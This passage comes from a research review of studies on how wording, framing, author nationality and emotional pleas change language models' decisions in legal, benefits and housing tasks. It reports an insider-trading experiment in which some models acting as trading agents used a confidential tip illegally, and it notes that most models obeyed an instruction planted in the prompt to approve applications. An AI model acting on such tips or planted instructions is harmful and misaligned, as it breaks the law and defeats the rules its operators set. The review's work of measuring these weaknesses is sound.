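The score of zero is limited evidence of sensitivity to wording, because each text had about 63 yes-or-no questions and a model failed the whole text if it got one wrong. Even a model that answered 99% of questions correctly, with errors scattered at random, would get all 63 right for only about 53% of the texts. These models were also not much better than chance on individual questions, so the score reflects both sensitivity to wording and inability to do the task.

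Some versions are different questions. One is whether the small-claims text is a courts question "based on the user's dissatisfaction with a store that closed permanently". The expected answer is "no" because that is the wrong reason, even though the text is about courts. A model that answers "yes" may have the right category and have ignored the reason. The negated versions are also weak, because a bare "no" in reply to "This is not a courts question, correct?" is ambiguous even between people. The comparison between a correct and an incorrect suggestion depends less on these problems, so it is more persuasive than the zero.

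*When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from FRAGILE's, studied negation in models that judge texts. The team asked 14 models, for example, whether a text was toxic and, separately, whether it was non-toxic. Other tasks covered truthfulness, grammar and whether an answer gave real help with a prohibited goal. A model that answers "yes" to both forms, or "no" to both, contradicts itself. Unlike the models in FRAGILE, these could reason before answering.

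The contradiction rate averaged 5.7% for GPT-5-mini, the most consistent judge, and 66.3% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The largest Llama and Qwen models had rates between 7% and 8%. Larger models were usually more consistent. One exception was a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, which contradicted itself on 70.9% of the toxicity items, compared with 5.7% for the 7-billion-parameter version. The results don't separate the effect of negation from run-to-run variation, which could account for some of the contradictions in the more consistent models.

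Llama models tended slightly towards "yes" and OpenAI's models slightly towards "no", whatever the question. If an office used such a model, the wording of its form would help or harm applicants. A model that leans towards "no" would refuse more applicants when asked "Is there good cause?" and approve more when asked "Is good cause lacking?"

### Names that should not matter

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) changed only the supposed author of each text. Four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) wrote 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, which produced 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no author, and others attributed the statement to a specific model, "a person" or a person from France, China or the United States.

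When no author was named, average agreement between every pair of models was above 90%. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered all four models' agreement with them. The overall drop was largest in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, at 6.2 percentage points. On international politics, DeepSeek's agreement fell by 24.4 points and Grok's by 14.2, while Mistral's drop was not statistically significant. On the war in Gaza, however, DeepSeek and Mistral agreed slightly more with statements attributed to a Chinese author.

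The facts did change in this experiment, because the author's nationality is information. Whether it should affect the answer depends on the task. DeepSeek gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when "a person" had written it and 0% when the author was from China, on the grounds that a Chinese person would be expected to hold the opposite view. This mismatch might be relevant to whether the attribution is genuine, but not to whether the argument is sound. Similarly, an office may give a doctor's letter more weight than an applicant's own account of an illness, but it would need a legal reason to read the same account differently because of the writer's nationality. The study is therefore closer to a test for discrimination than a test of framing in the narrow sense.

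A fictional company name can have an even larger effect. In an experiment on insider trading, researchers told seven models to act as a trading agent for a firm in financial trouble. The agent received a confidential tip about a merger and a warning that management would disapprove of using it. The researchers wrote 36 versions of the scenario with different names, formatting and phrasing, and ran each 300 times. Three models never broke the law with one version but did so in 70% to 88% of runs with another.

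Some of the rewrites changed content as well as style. In the original, the tip comes from a "reliable source" and the stock "will skyrocket". In one rewrite, it comes from "a contact", the deal will be announced "tomorrow", and the stock "should jump significantly". The rewrite makes the profit sound less certain and more immediate, which could change how tempting the trade is. But it doesn't make the trade any more lawful, so a model applying the law should have refused in both cases.

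This objection doesn't apply to the test with company names, because the names have no legal significance. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, traded illegally in 88.3% of runs when its employer was called Phoenix Asset Management and in 43.0% when it was called Meridian Partners. With 300 runs for each name, chance can't plausibly explain the 45-point gap.

The GPT and Claude models in the experiment refused to trade in every version. That is reassuring for this scenario, but it doesn't show that wording generally has little effect on their decisions. Refusing may have been so much more likely than trading that none of the 36 variations could change the outcome. A case in which the law was less clear would be a harder test.

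## Experiments that find small effects when explicit rules are given

Most of the large effects described so far come from cases without a fixed answer, such as court disputes or advice about a risky treatment, but in much office work an official compares a number in the file with a written limit. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) tested whether an emotional story can lead a language model to break such a rule, and found that it almost never did in their main experiment.

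### A mortgage the rules refuse

One of the nine cases is a mortgage application. The rules require a credit score of at least 680, and the applicant scores 672 but meets the other conditions. In the emotional version, the applicant adds a personal plea. In the strongest pleas, they describe severe anxiety and days spent unable to get out of bed, and ask for an exception. In the neutral version, the applicant adds a text of about the same length, such as one thanking the office for its time. Neither text changes the credit score, so the model should refuse both times. If the score rises to 700, it should approve.

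The change to 700 is a positive control, which alters a relevant fact to test whether the model changes its decision when it should. Without it, a model that refused everyone would look perfectly resistant to emotional appeals.

The other cases are two loans, three grade appeals and three decisions about priority in emergency care. Every case has three levels of emotional intensity, two writing styles and three conditions (emotional, neutral and changed fact), which makes 162 prompts in total. Eight models, including Mistral 7B, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, answered each emotional and neutral prompt 20 times at a temperature of 0.7. This produced 16,564 valid answers.

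On average, the emotional stories lowered the approval rate by 0.1 percentage points, and the most intense stories did not have a clearly larger effect than the mildest. Only Mistral showed a statistically detectable shift, of 2.6 points towards refusal. It also failed more often to give a valid answer after neutral texts than after emotional ones, which could explain the shift.

### Effect size and equivalence

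Chun and Elkins report an effect size of *h* = 0.003, compared with 0.3 to 0.8 in studies of people. Cohen's *h* measures the distance between two proportions:

*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂

In the formula, a change of one percentage point counts for more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. The models approved about 35% of cases. From that rate, an *h* of 0.3 would raise approvals to about 50%, and an *h* of 0.8 would raise them to about 74%. An *h* of 0.003 would change them by roughly a seventh of a percentage point.

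A result near zero can also mean that a study was too small to detect an effect. Researchers can address this with an equivalence test. They choose a margin within which they would consider any effect too small to matter, then check whether the whole confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) lies inside it. Chun and Elkins chose 3 percentage points in either direction. Their interval runs from −1.7 to +1.4 points, so an average shift of more than 3 points is unlikely in these cases.

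The test covers only the average shift, not individual flips. In 6,734 matched pairs, 194 decisions changed (2.9%), 88 towards approval and 106 towards refusal. Chun and Elkins attribute these flips to random sampling, which is plausible at a temperature of 0.7. But they also ran the experiment at temperature zero with six models, where the average shift was again −0.1 points and the flip rate was 6.3%. Sampling can't easily explain those flips. Some probably came from the difference in text and cancelled out in the average.

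### Removing the instruction to ignore the story

The main prompt helps the model a lot by labeling the story inadmissible and telling the model to ignore it, and the rules repeat that personal hardship doesn't count. Chun and Elkins therefore ran ablations, tests that remove or change one part of a set-up to see whether the result depends on it.

| Change to the prompt or case | Shift in approvals (points) | 95% confidence interval |
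|---|---|---|
| No instruction to ignore the story | +1.0 | −2.5 to +4.6 |
| No rules against hardship stories | −0.3 | −3.8 to +3.1 |
| Story placed among the facts | +1.1 | −2.5 to +4.8 |
| No such rules, and story among the facts | +2.4 | −1.1 to +5.8 |
| Answer in free text | −0.8 | −4.2 to +2.8 |
| Unfamiliar limits, such as a credit score of 723 | +0.2 | −7.3 to +7.7 |

None of these shifts differs reliably from zero. However, every interval extends beyond the 3-point margin, so none of the ablations passes the equivalence test that the main experiment passed. Chun and Elkins describe the +2.4 result as within the margin, which is true of the estimate but not of its interval.

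The intervals may be wider than necessary. With the unfamiliar limits, all three models made the correct decision every time and no model's approval rate changed for any case, yet the interval spans 15 points. That test also makes it unlikely that the models had memorised the answers for common credit limits.

None of the ablations clearly removed both the explicit instruction and the rules against hardship stories. The test without the instruction kept the rules, and the test without the rules started from the prompt that included the instruction. The paper is also inconsistent about which models were in the no-instruction test. The main text lists all eight, but an appendix says only open-source models were included, because commercial providers restricted the necessary changes. If the appendix is right, the result provides no evidence about GPT or Claude models.

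A further test used 27 more persuasive stories written by another language model. Approvals rose by 0.6 points, with an interval from −3.6 to +4.8. The reported flip rate was 43.2%. Two unrelated decisions would differ about 45% of the time when a third of cases get approval, so the researchers may have paired answers from different cases by mistake.

### The immigration cases

Chun and Elkins later added five immigration cases with firm limits, such as a 365-day deadline for claiming asylum. Across 14,183 valid answers, emotional stories raised approvals by 0.8 percentage points, with an interval from 0.4 to 1.1. This effect is detectable but within the 3-point margin.

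Almost all of the average increase in approvals came from one model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Its approvals rose by 6.1 points, which adds about 0.8 points to the average across eight models. Mistral's approvals fell by 0.2 points, and the other six models didn't shift. An office that used the Llama model would have to plan for a rise of 6.1 points rather than 0.8. Llama also passed only 45.4% of the positive controls, so it wasn't applying these rules reliably. But weak rule-following doesn't always make a model susceptible to stories, since Mistral passed only 40.5% and barely shifted.

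The asylum stories of torture and persecution did not change any model's approval rate. This is strong evidence that such stories don't affect models' decisions when a deadline has no exceptions. Chun and Elkins excluded rules with many waivers, because a moving story might legitimately help an applicant qualify for one. Ms Lind's housing-benefit case has such an exception, "good cause for the delay", so we can't infer from the immigration results how a model would treat her letter.

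### How far the conclusion reaches

Chun and Elkins conclude that models resist emotional framing roughly 100 times better than people do, but their human figures come from other tasks. Two large reviews of framing studies each found an average effect of about 0.31. The 1981 disease problem produces an effect of about 1.05, but it has no correct answer. Nobody gave the nine cases to human officials, and a loan officer who reads "minimum 680" and "score 672" might also refuse the loan almost every time.

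The closest human comparison is Steblay and colleagues' review of 48 studies in which judges told jurors to disregard inadmissible evidence. It found effects of 0.30 to 0.45. But the jurors had a harder task, because inadmissible evidence can still bear on whether a defendant is guilty, while a sad story has no bearing on whether 672 is less than 680.

The ratio is also unstable because its denominator is almost zero. The confidence interval includes a shift of 1.7 points, or an *h* of about 0.036. Using that value as the denominator reduces the ratio for the lower human estimate from 100 to about eight.

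The positive controls, which made a decisive change to the documents, succeeded in 82.2% of 1,946 tests. In four financial and medical cases, the rate was 97% to 100%, so the models weren't just repeating a habitual answer. In two of the grade appeals, it was only 44.1% and 55.3%. If a model often fails to respond to a decisive change in the documents, its failure to respond to a story is weak evidence of good judgement.

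Models that resist stories can still be manipulated. When the researchers planted an instruction to approve in the prompt, seven of the eight models largely complied. Both results make sense if the models mostly follow the instructions in the prompt. In that case, a clear rule protects the decision only as long as nobody adds a competing instruction.

### Could rigid scoring create the large effects?

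Some apparent sensitivity to wording comes from how researchers score the answers. If a scoring program searches for the word "backdate" and the model writes, "Benefit should run from 3 March," the program counts a decision to backdate as a different or missing answer. Other programs compare only the probabilities of the option letters, not the written replies.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation with seven models, six sets of questions and 12 prompt templates. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 model ranged from 25% to 90% under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a second language model judged whether each reply matched the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to half a percentage point, and the ranking of models became much more stable. For mathematics, the two methods gave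 similar results because the rigid scoring program already recognised equivalent expressions.

This is a serious objection to the early studies of test scores, but the researchers' own human check shows that wording still mattered. People marked answers to 50 questions from each set under all 12 templates, and only 73% of questions were answered consistently right or consistently wrong. The share was 86% for Gemma 2 on the science questions and 52% on a set of very hard questions. The wording therefore decided whether Gemma got some individual questions right, even though its average accuracy was almost constant. These figures aren't comparable to flip rates between two prompts, because an answer has more chances to change across 12 templates.

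Using a model as the judge could also hide sensitivity to wording or add to it. *JudgeSense* (2026) raises this concern and argues that researchers should measure the judge's own sensitivity. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two equivalent instructions led GPT-4o-mini to the same majority verdict on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on seven. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) reports that small changes to a judge's prompt can change its results by 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the models.

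These findings are only a limited challenge to the work of Hua and colleagues. Their judge was given the correct answer, which makes the task easier than choosing the better of two replies, and switching to a different judge barely changed the results on the science questions.

Rigid scoring can't easily explain the large effects on decisions. Hwang and colleagues asked for a fixed label in both their framing and paraphrase tests, yet value-laden retelling flipped far more court rulings than paraphrase did. Outside research, if an office's own software reads answers rigidly, a misread reply can affect someone's benefit.

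Vague prompts may also explain some of the sensitivity to wording. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) found that performance varied more with wording when prompts gave minimal instructions than when they gave specific ones. This fits the small effects found with explicit rules, since a prompt that defines the decision precisely leaves less for the model to infer from tone.

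### Paraphrases of an open choice

Open questions don't always produce large effects either. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked models which of two things to deal with first. In one case, rain was falling on a dog in a waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolour. Models often chose the dog, although the painting was in more immediate danger.

The researchers had another model paraphrase the questions and kept the 262 versions that two further models judged equivalent. Across four models, the share of answers favouring the person or animal changed by between −5.6 and +2.1 percentage points, and every confidence interval included zero. These results don't prove equivalence, because all four intervals extend beyond the 3-point margin that Chun and Elkins used. The comparison also covers only average rates, not how often individual answers flipped.

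Adding a principle changed the models' choices much more than restating the facts did. Li and colleagues inserted a sentence into the models' reasoning saying that protecting a living being should take priority over property. In the four models tested this way, the sentence raised the choice of the person or animal by 19 to 38 points, while a reminder of the physical facts moved choices towards the object by only 0.7 to 5.2 points. Value-laden retelling may work similarly, by suggesting a principle when the prompt doesn't provide one, but this experiment didn't test that.

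### Which explanation fits best

| Experiment | Decision | Change in wording | Models | Scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chun and Elkins, main cases | Mostly clear limits | Emotional story beside the facts | Eight, small and commercial | Fixed label | −0.1 points on average; 2.9% flips |
| Chun and Elkins, "substantial progress" | Open judgement | Emotional story beside the facts | The same eight | Fixed label | +8.2 points on average |
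| Li and colleagues | Open judgement | Paraphrase | Four recent models | Mostly a model reading free text | −5.6 to +2.1 points on average |
| Hwang and colleagues, court cases | Open judgement | Value-laden retelling of the facts | Three small models | Fixed label, majority of ten | 39.9% to 49.2% flips |

The last column mixes average shifts with flip rates, so its numbers aren't directly comparable, but the table still helps rule out some explanations. Scoring can't be the main difference, because both the smallest and the largest effects came from fixed labels. Model size alone doesn't explain the differences either, since Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters had an average shift of zero in the main cases, while the closely related Llama 3.1 model of the same size produced the 39.9% in the last row.

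The most informative comparison comes from three borderline cases that Chun and Elkins added, using the same models and the same kind of story. A loan applicant with a score of exactly 680 was approved every time, with or without the story. In another case, a student who had finished 40% of an assignment had to show "substantial progress", and the story raised approvals by 8.2 points overall. Llama 3 8B's approvals changed by 50 points and Grok's by 36.8. Having to interpret a vague phrase may have made the decision sensitive to the story, whereas being close to a numerical limit did not.

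This favours the explanation that a decisive rule leaves little for wording to change. In the earlier formula, the rule gives the correct answer such a large lead that a story can't overturn it. But the evidence is thin, because the interval for the student's case runs from −1.5 to +17.9 and that shift was the largest among many comparisons. The borderline medical case also divided the models' answers, yet the story lowered approvals by only 0.6 points, with a similarly wide interval.

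The type of wording could instead explain the small effects. Chun and Elkins added a story to facts that stayed the same word for word, while Hwang and colleagues rewrote the facts themselves. A model can ignore a separate plea much more easily than a slanted description of the evidence it has to use. No experiment here tests what happens when the facts are retold in value-laden language and the model is given a firm limit, so the two explanations can't yet be separated.

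A direct test would vary the rule and the wording separately. Ms Lind applied 98 days after losing her job. One regulation would forbid the office from backdating any application made more than 90 days after a job loss, while the other would allow this for "good cause". The same models would judge her file under both regulations, once with a moving passage about something irrelevant, such as how much she loves her flat, and once with the facts retold in value-laden terms. Plain paraphrases and identical repeat runs would provide the baselines, and human caseworkers could decide the same files.

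If clear rules protect decisions, the slanted retelling should change many decisions under "good cause" but hardly any under the 90-day limit. If it changes about as many under both, the slant in the facts matters more than the type of rule. The first result would be reassuring mainly for decisions that a rules engine could make without a language model.

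## Repeated tests on legal questions

A rules engine can check whether Ms Lind applied within 90 days, but deciding whether eleven days in hospital amount to "good cause" requires interpretation. Researchers have tested how consistently language models answer legal questions that need interpretation, by asking the same question many times and by rewording it.

### The same appeal, twenty times

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three leading models of the time on 500 decisions of the US federal courts of appeals in which the judges had disagreed about who should win. OpenAI's o1 condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of the best arguments for each side. It also changed the names, because the tested models had almost certainly seen the original opinions in training. Each model reasoned step by step and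 named the party that should win, answering every question 20 times at temperature zero.

| Model | Questions with conflicting answers | Answers agreeing with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 of 500 (10.6%) | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 215 of 500 (43.0%) | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 252 of 500 (50.4%) | 46.4% |

A question counted as unstable if at least one of its 20 answers differed from the rest, so these rates are higher than the chance that two runs disagree. Suppose a model gives its less common answer in one run out of 20 on average. It has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 runs, but two officials who each ask once would get different answers only 9.5% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini had many questions with only one or two differing answers, while Claude's unstable questions did not show this pattern.

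The rounding differences described earlier are a likely cause. The researchers also ran o1, whose temperature is fixed at one, on 50 of the questions. It gave conflicting answers on 14 of them (28%, plus or minus 12 points), so it was probably more consistent than GPT-4o, despite the randomness this temperature adds.

More consistent answers weren't more accurate. Claude gave conflicting answers to a quarter as many questions as GPT-4o, but its answers matched the courts' decisions about as often. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme describe the models' small departures from 50% accuracy as statistically significant, but their margin of error of one percentage point treats the 20 answers to each question as independent. If only the 500 questions are treated as independent, the margin is more than four points, and none of the three models did clearly better or worse than chance.

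A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers in each pair differed in how much weight they gave the arguments. In one case about commercial speech, the outcome depended on whether a restriction was "no more extensive than is necessary", and the models' answers to that question varied between runs. This is a problem for an office that relies on a supervisor to check the model's work, because the supervisor would see one competent analysis with nothing in it to suggest that another run could favour the other side.

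The questions that were answered inconsistently also tended to differ from model to model. Each of the three models gave inconsistent answers to only 24 of the same questions, including two about social security and one about immigration. An office that had identified the questions its current model answers inconsistently would have to repeat that work after changing models.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare the models to a Virginia judge who lost his post after he tossed a coin in a custody dispute. The comparison somewhat overstates the randomness of a model that favours the same party in 19 runs out of 20, but a person who loses because of the one different answer has still lost by chance.

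### Matching outcomes and matching reasons

Another study of identical prompts reported much lower consistency on complex tasks, partly because of how the researcher scored the answers. *Same Question, Different Answers* (National Law Review, 2025), written by the researcher, summarizes 12,000 runs on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The researcher ran each task 1,000 times, with settings chosen to make the output as consistent as possible. The ranges run from the lowest to the highest result among the four models.

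| Type of task | Complex version | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Legal knowledge, multiple choice | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Legal analysis of new facts | 17–61% | 62–92% |
| Research, with citations | below 26% | 21–75% |

Two answers counted as consistent only if their reasoning and outcome both matched in meaning. "No" and "unenforceable" would match as answers about a contract clause. If one run refused Ms Lind because she was at home for 87 days, and another refused her because a relative could have applied on her behalf, the pair would count as inconsistent despite the shared outcome. Such differences in reasoning matter to an office that has to explain its decisions. Because the measure includes reasoning, 17% consistency doesn't imply that 83% of outcomes changed, and the article gives no separate figure for outcomes.

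The complex tasks also contained more and longer subtasks. If a model repeats its answer on each of five independent subtasks 90% of the time, it will repeat all five answers only 59% of the time. The drop from the simpler to the complex version could therefore come largely from small inconsistencies adding up. The near-perfect scores for legal knowledge need similar caution, because a multiple-choice answer has far less room to vary than a written analysis.

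The author argues that human inconsistency follows patterns, such as fatigue or political views, while a model's inconsistency is random and has no trigger. The claim about humans has support, but a test that only repeats identical prompts can't show that a model's inconsistency has no trigger, because it holds every possible trigger constant, including the wording.

### Nine ways to ask about an insurance policy

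Judges have already consulted language models about the meaning of words. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), the court had to consider whether a contractor's insurance policy for "landscaping" covered installing an in-ground trampoline. Judge Kevin Newsom suggested in a separate opinion that language models could help find a word's ordinary meaning because they are trained on an enormous range of everyday text.

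Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested that suggestion on 138 invented insurance claims based on real policies. An earlier version of the study had the title *Not Ready for the Bench*. Fifteen models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, had to decide whether the policy covered each claim. The researchers asked in nine ways, for example:

- "is John covered by the insurance—yes or no?"
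- the same question ending in "no or yes"
- whether the model agrees, or disagrees, that John is covered
- whether the model agrees, or disagrees, that he is not covered
- a choice between options A and B, in either order

Each of the 15 models judged 138 claims, which makes 2,070 model-claim pairs. The model reached the same conclusion under all nine wordings in only nine of these pairs. For the instruction-trained Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the share of claims judged covered changed by 46 percentage points when the question changed from "do you agree that John is covered" to "do you agree that John is not covered."

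Some of this inconsistency comes from models giving the same answer whatever the question. A model that always answered "yes" or "A" would find John covered under five of the wordings and not covered under the other four. The smallest instruction-trained Llama model split five to four on 129 of the 138 claims, as it would if it answered this way. GPT-4 was much more consistent, reaching the same conclusion under at least seven of the nine wordings on 125 claims.

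Some wordings would confuse people too, such as asking whether one disagrees that John is not covered. But even without the four most disruptive wordings, the models were unanimous on only a third of the items. As Purushothama and colleagues point out, anyone with an interest in the result could keep rewording the question until the model gives the answer they want. A caseworker could do this without noticing, by treating an unexpected answer as a sign that the question was unclear.

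The researchers also compared the models' answers with those from an earlier study, in which about 30 people judged each claim. They used *R*², the share of the variation in the human answers that a straight line through the model's scores can account for, with 1 as a perfect fit. GPT-4 had the highest *R*², 0.60, and most of the models were far below it. When GPT-4's scores were converted into verdicts, using a threshold set from the human answers, the verdicts matched the human majority 83% of the time. Always answering "covered" would have matched it 61% of the time.

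Purushothama and colleagues consider an error in one claim out of six too many for a court. They also cite a study by Martínez, in which GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of questions from real US cases. Martínez draws a more favourable conclusion because the courts agreed with laypeople no more often than GPT-4 did. The two studies report roughly similar numbers, so the dispute is about whether to compare the model with a perfect reader or with a judge.

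Most of the 15 models had little or no training beyond text prediction and basic instruction following. The researchers chose them because Newsom's argument rests on the amount of text a model has seen. The results are therefore weaker evidence about the products an office would buy today. According to Purushothama and colleagues, a 2026 follow-up by Petersen and colleagues found that GPT-5 was relatively robust to rewording when it reasoned before answering, but its answers still correlated poorly with human judgements. If that holds for other reasoning models, the nine-wording test may soon detect little variation, but the models' answers about ordinary meaning could still differ from the public's.

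### Where different models agree

Arbel and Hoffman (2026), two law professors who support using language models to interpret contracts, found a task on which the models' answers were both consistent and usually right. In *Generative Gap Filling*, they removed a negotiated term from real contracts and asked lay readers, experienced lawyers and language models to predict it from the rest of the document. Lay readers were right about half the time, lawyers 59% and models 88%. Different models with different prompts kept returning the same answer.

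As a form of positive control, they also rewrote parts of a contract so that it favoured the other side. The predictions changed accordingly, so the models weren't just repeating standard terms. However, the models were almost perfect when the missing term was commercially normal and right only about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed on something unusual. A model might similarly do better with a benefits regulation that resembles most others than with one that departs from them.

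The task is easier in one respect than most legal disputes, because both parties had agreed on the missing term and the rest of the contract was written to fit it. Cases that reach an appeal court, by contrast, get there because the documents support more than one answer.

Models can agree on a legal question even when the law is unclear. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers to Thai bar-exam questions. All 29 agreed where the grading rules prescribed the result. Where the rules didn't, the examiners split two to one over how heavily to penalise an answer that lacked the decisive citation. Both readings were coherent, but 22 of the 26 models gave marks in or near the majority's range, and none consistently adopted the minority's. An office that got the same answer from several models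 might never learn that a qualified examiner would have read the rule differently.

On other questions, the choice of model matters more than any wording. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner reports 158,388 answers from five systems about whether to break a contract when a better offer comes along and the other party can be fully compensated. GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. All the models correctly calculated the price at which breaking the contract would become profitable, but they differed in what they advised a client to do.

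Telling the model to "act as the client's attorney" raised Claude Opus 4.1's rate by 24.4 percentage points, lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21.0 and left GPT-5's at 100%. Offices often begin their standing instructions with such a role. On this evidence, an office that changes supplier can't assume that "you are an experienced benefits officer" will have the same effect, or even shift decisions in the same direction. However, the law leaves a client free to choose between performing and paying damages, while an official applying a regulation has less freedom.

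### Precedent and sympathy

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The participants decided a simulated appeal in an international war-crimes case. The experiment varied how sympathetically the file portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent, which gave four versions of the case.

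GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy. Law students had done the same in the original experiment, while judges had responded to sympathy and not to precedent. The result for judges is fairly imprecise because only 31 took part, about eight for each of the four versions. GPT-4o's result fits the mortgage experiment, in which an emotional plea didn't change the decision but a change to a decisive fact usually did.

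Commentators disagree about whether this makes GPT-4o a good judge. Norton (2025), a US bankruptcy judge, quotes Posner and Saran's view that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome. Posner and Saran add that GPT-4o decided much as students do, so unless students are better judges than professionals, GPT-4o must be the worse judge. That argument assumes that experience explains the difference between students and judges and improves judges' decisions, but experience could also make judges more confident about following their sympathies. By contrast, Kieffaber (2025), in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Public Policy*, argues that people who believe the words of a law should decide cases ought to welcome a machine that applies them predictably.

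A benefits official has less room to depart from the rules than a federal judge, so the model's behaviour may suit the official's job better than the judge's. But some rules make hardship relevant. Under a "good cause" rule, the official can consider Ms Lind's illness, and a model that disregards every sympathetic detail could apply that rule badly even if its decisions looked consistent. Posner and Saran also tried several prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the human judges, and none worked. An instruction to give hardship its proper weight might also fail, although a test of one model on one war-crimes case is limited evidence for that.

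*How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report on a lecture by Posner, describes the same adherence to rules in a later experiment on choice of law, which concerns which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the war-crimes experiment or the 500-question test on the newest models. The GPT-5 follow-up suggests that stability may have improved, but it tested rewording, not repeated runs on split appeals.

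### From appeals to routine claims

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose cases that had divided experienced judges. Most benefit claims would not divide anyone, so the reported rates of 10.6% to 50.4% are not estimates for an ordinary caseload. An official also has guidance that an appeal court may lack. If a court or ministry has already decided that a hospital stay of more than a week is good cause, deciding Ms Lind's case is close to a numerical check, and the experiments with explicit rules are a better guide to how a model would behave.

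Unsettled legal questions could still affect many people because offices decide so many claims. As a hypothetical example, suppose an office handles 10,000 claims a year, 5% depend on a phrase with no settled meaning, and two runs of the model disagree on a tenth of those. Each year, 50 people's results would depend on which run the office happened to use. The loser in an appeal court can see from a dissenting opinion that the question was close, but a claimant can't see this from a model's single answer.

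Routine files can also be harder than appeals because of how they are written. The 500 questions presented both sides' arguments at equal strength in neutral prose, whereas Ms Lind's file contains her own letter and no opposing brief. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* tested this difference in language by rewriting legal test questions, first in calm everyday language and then in the language of someone in distress. Of three leading models, at least one was almost unaffected, and at least one got steadily worse as the language became less like a lawyer's. Distressed wording sometimes improved the answer by emphasising an important detail. An office that tested its model only on files written by lawyers could therefore miss a weakness that affects the applicants least able to write in that style.

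## Tests on case files from public services

In real case files, applicants leave questions blank, and officials write in abbreviations that only their colleagues understand. The files are also confidential, so researchers often have to use models small enough to run on their own computers. As a result, most of the evidence from real files comes from models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

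### Ranking homeless households in St. Louis

St. Louis doesn't have enough long-term housing for everyone who needs it, so the city ranks homeless households by vulnerability. It scores them with the VI-SPDAT, which adds up points from a questionnaire on topics such as housing history and health, and the RMFS, which measures medical frailty. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could set these priorities.

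The study began with ten pairs of household profiles based on the city's records. For each pair, the model had to assign one household to transitional housing, which lasts longer and includes support, and the other to an emergency shelter. Eight models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, judged every pair ten times. Some versions of the prompt also included a prediction of whether each household would become homeless again.

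The models mostly gave the same answer when given the same pair of households ten times, but they were inconsistent between pairs. Without the predictions, a model might favour the needier household in one pair and the one with better prospects in another, as lay people had done in an earlier study. When the models were given only the predictions, almost all consistently favoured the household with better prospects. The exception was GPT-3.5, which chose the needier household in 94% of its answers.

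The second task used real questionnaires from 2021 to 2024. Because these were confidential, the researchers used only two small models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion. Each model compared households two at a time, and an algorithm turned the results into a ranking. The 698 families alone form 243,253 possible pairs, so the researchers included each pair with a probability of 0.4. They ran the procedure twice with each model and compared the two rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means the order is identical and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

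| Group | Households | Llama, first and second ranking | DeepSeek, first and second ranking | Model rankings and VI-SPDAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 325 | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.19 to 0.12 |
| Families | 698 | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.20 to 0.22 |
| Young people | 561 | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.06 |

With correlations this low, a family near the top of one list could easily be near the bottom of the other. But the figures don't measure how often a model changed its answer about the same pair. Pokharel and colleagues don't say whether both rankings used the same pairs. If each used a fresh sample, only about 40% of the pairs in the second would also have been in the first. A model could then give the same answer about a pair every time and still produce two different rankings, if its choices were circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A).

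Sampling alone can't explain the result, though. Each single adult was in about 130 comparisons, so if a model's choices had followed a clear order, a different sample would hardly have changed the ranking. If the model had chosen at random, the share of comparisons each person won would have varied by about 4 percentage points. By a rough calculation, real differences of only 2 or 3 points on top of that would produce a correlation of 0.25. Llama's choices therefore contained very little stable information about who should come first, whether because they changed between runs or because they were circular.

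The near-zero correlations with the official scores are harder to interpret. The models had to choose which household to prioritise for transitional housing, but the prompt didn't mention that the city puts the most vulnerable first. A model that favoured households with better prospects would rank them in roughly the opposite order. This might explain why Llama's rankings correlated slightly negatively with the VI-SPDAT in all three groups. The VI-SPDAT is also a questionable standard, since critics argue that it is biased against some groups and oversimplifies their needs. A model given the scoring rules might have matched it more closely, but ordinary software can already add up the points.

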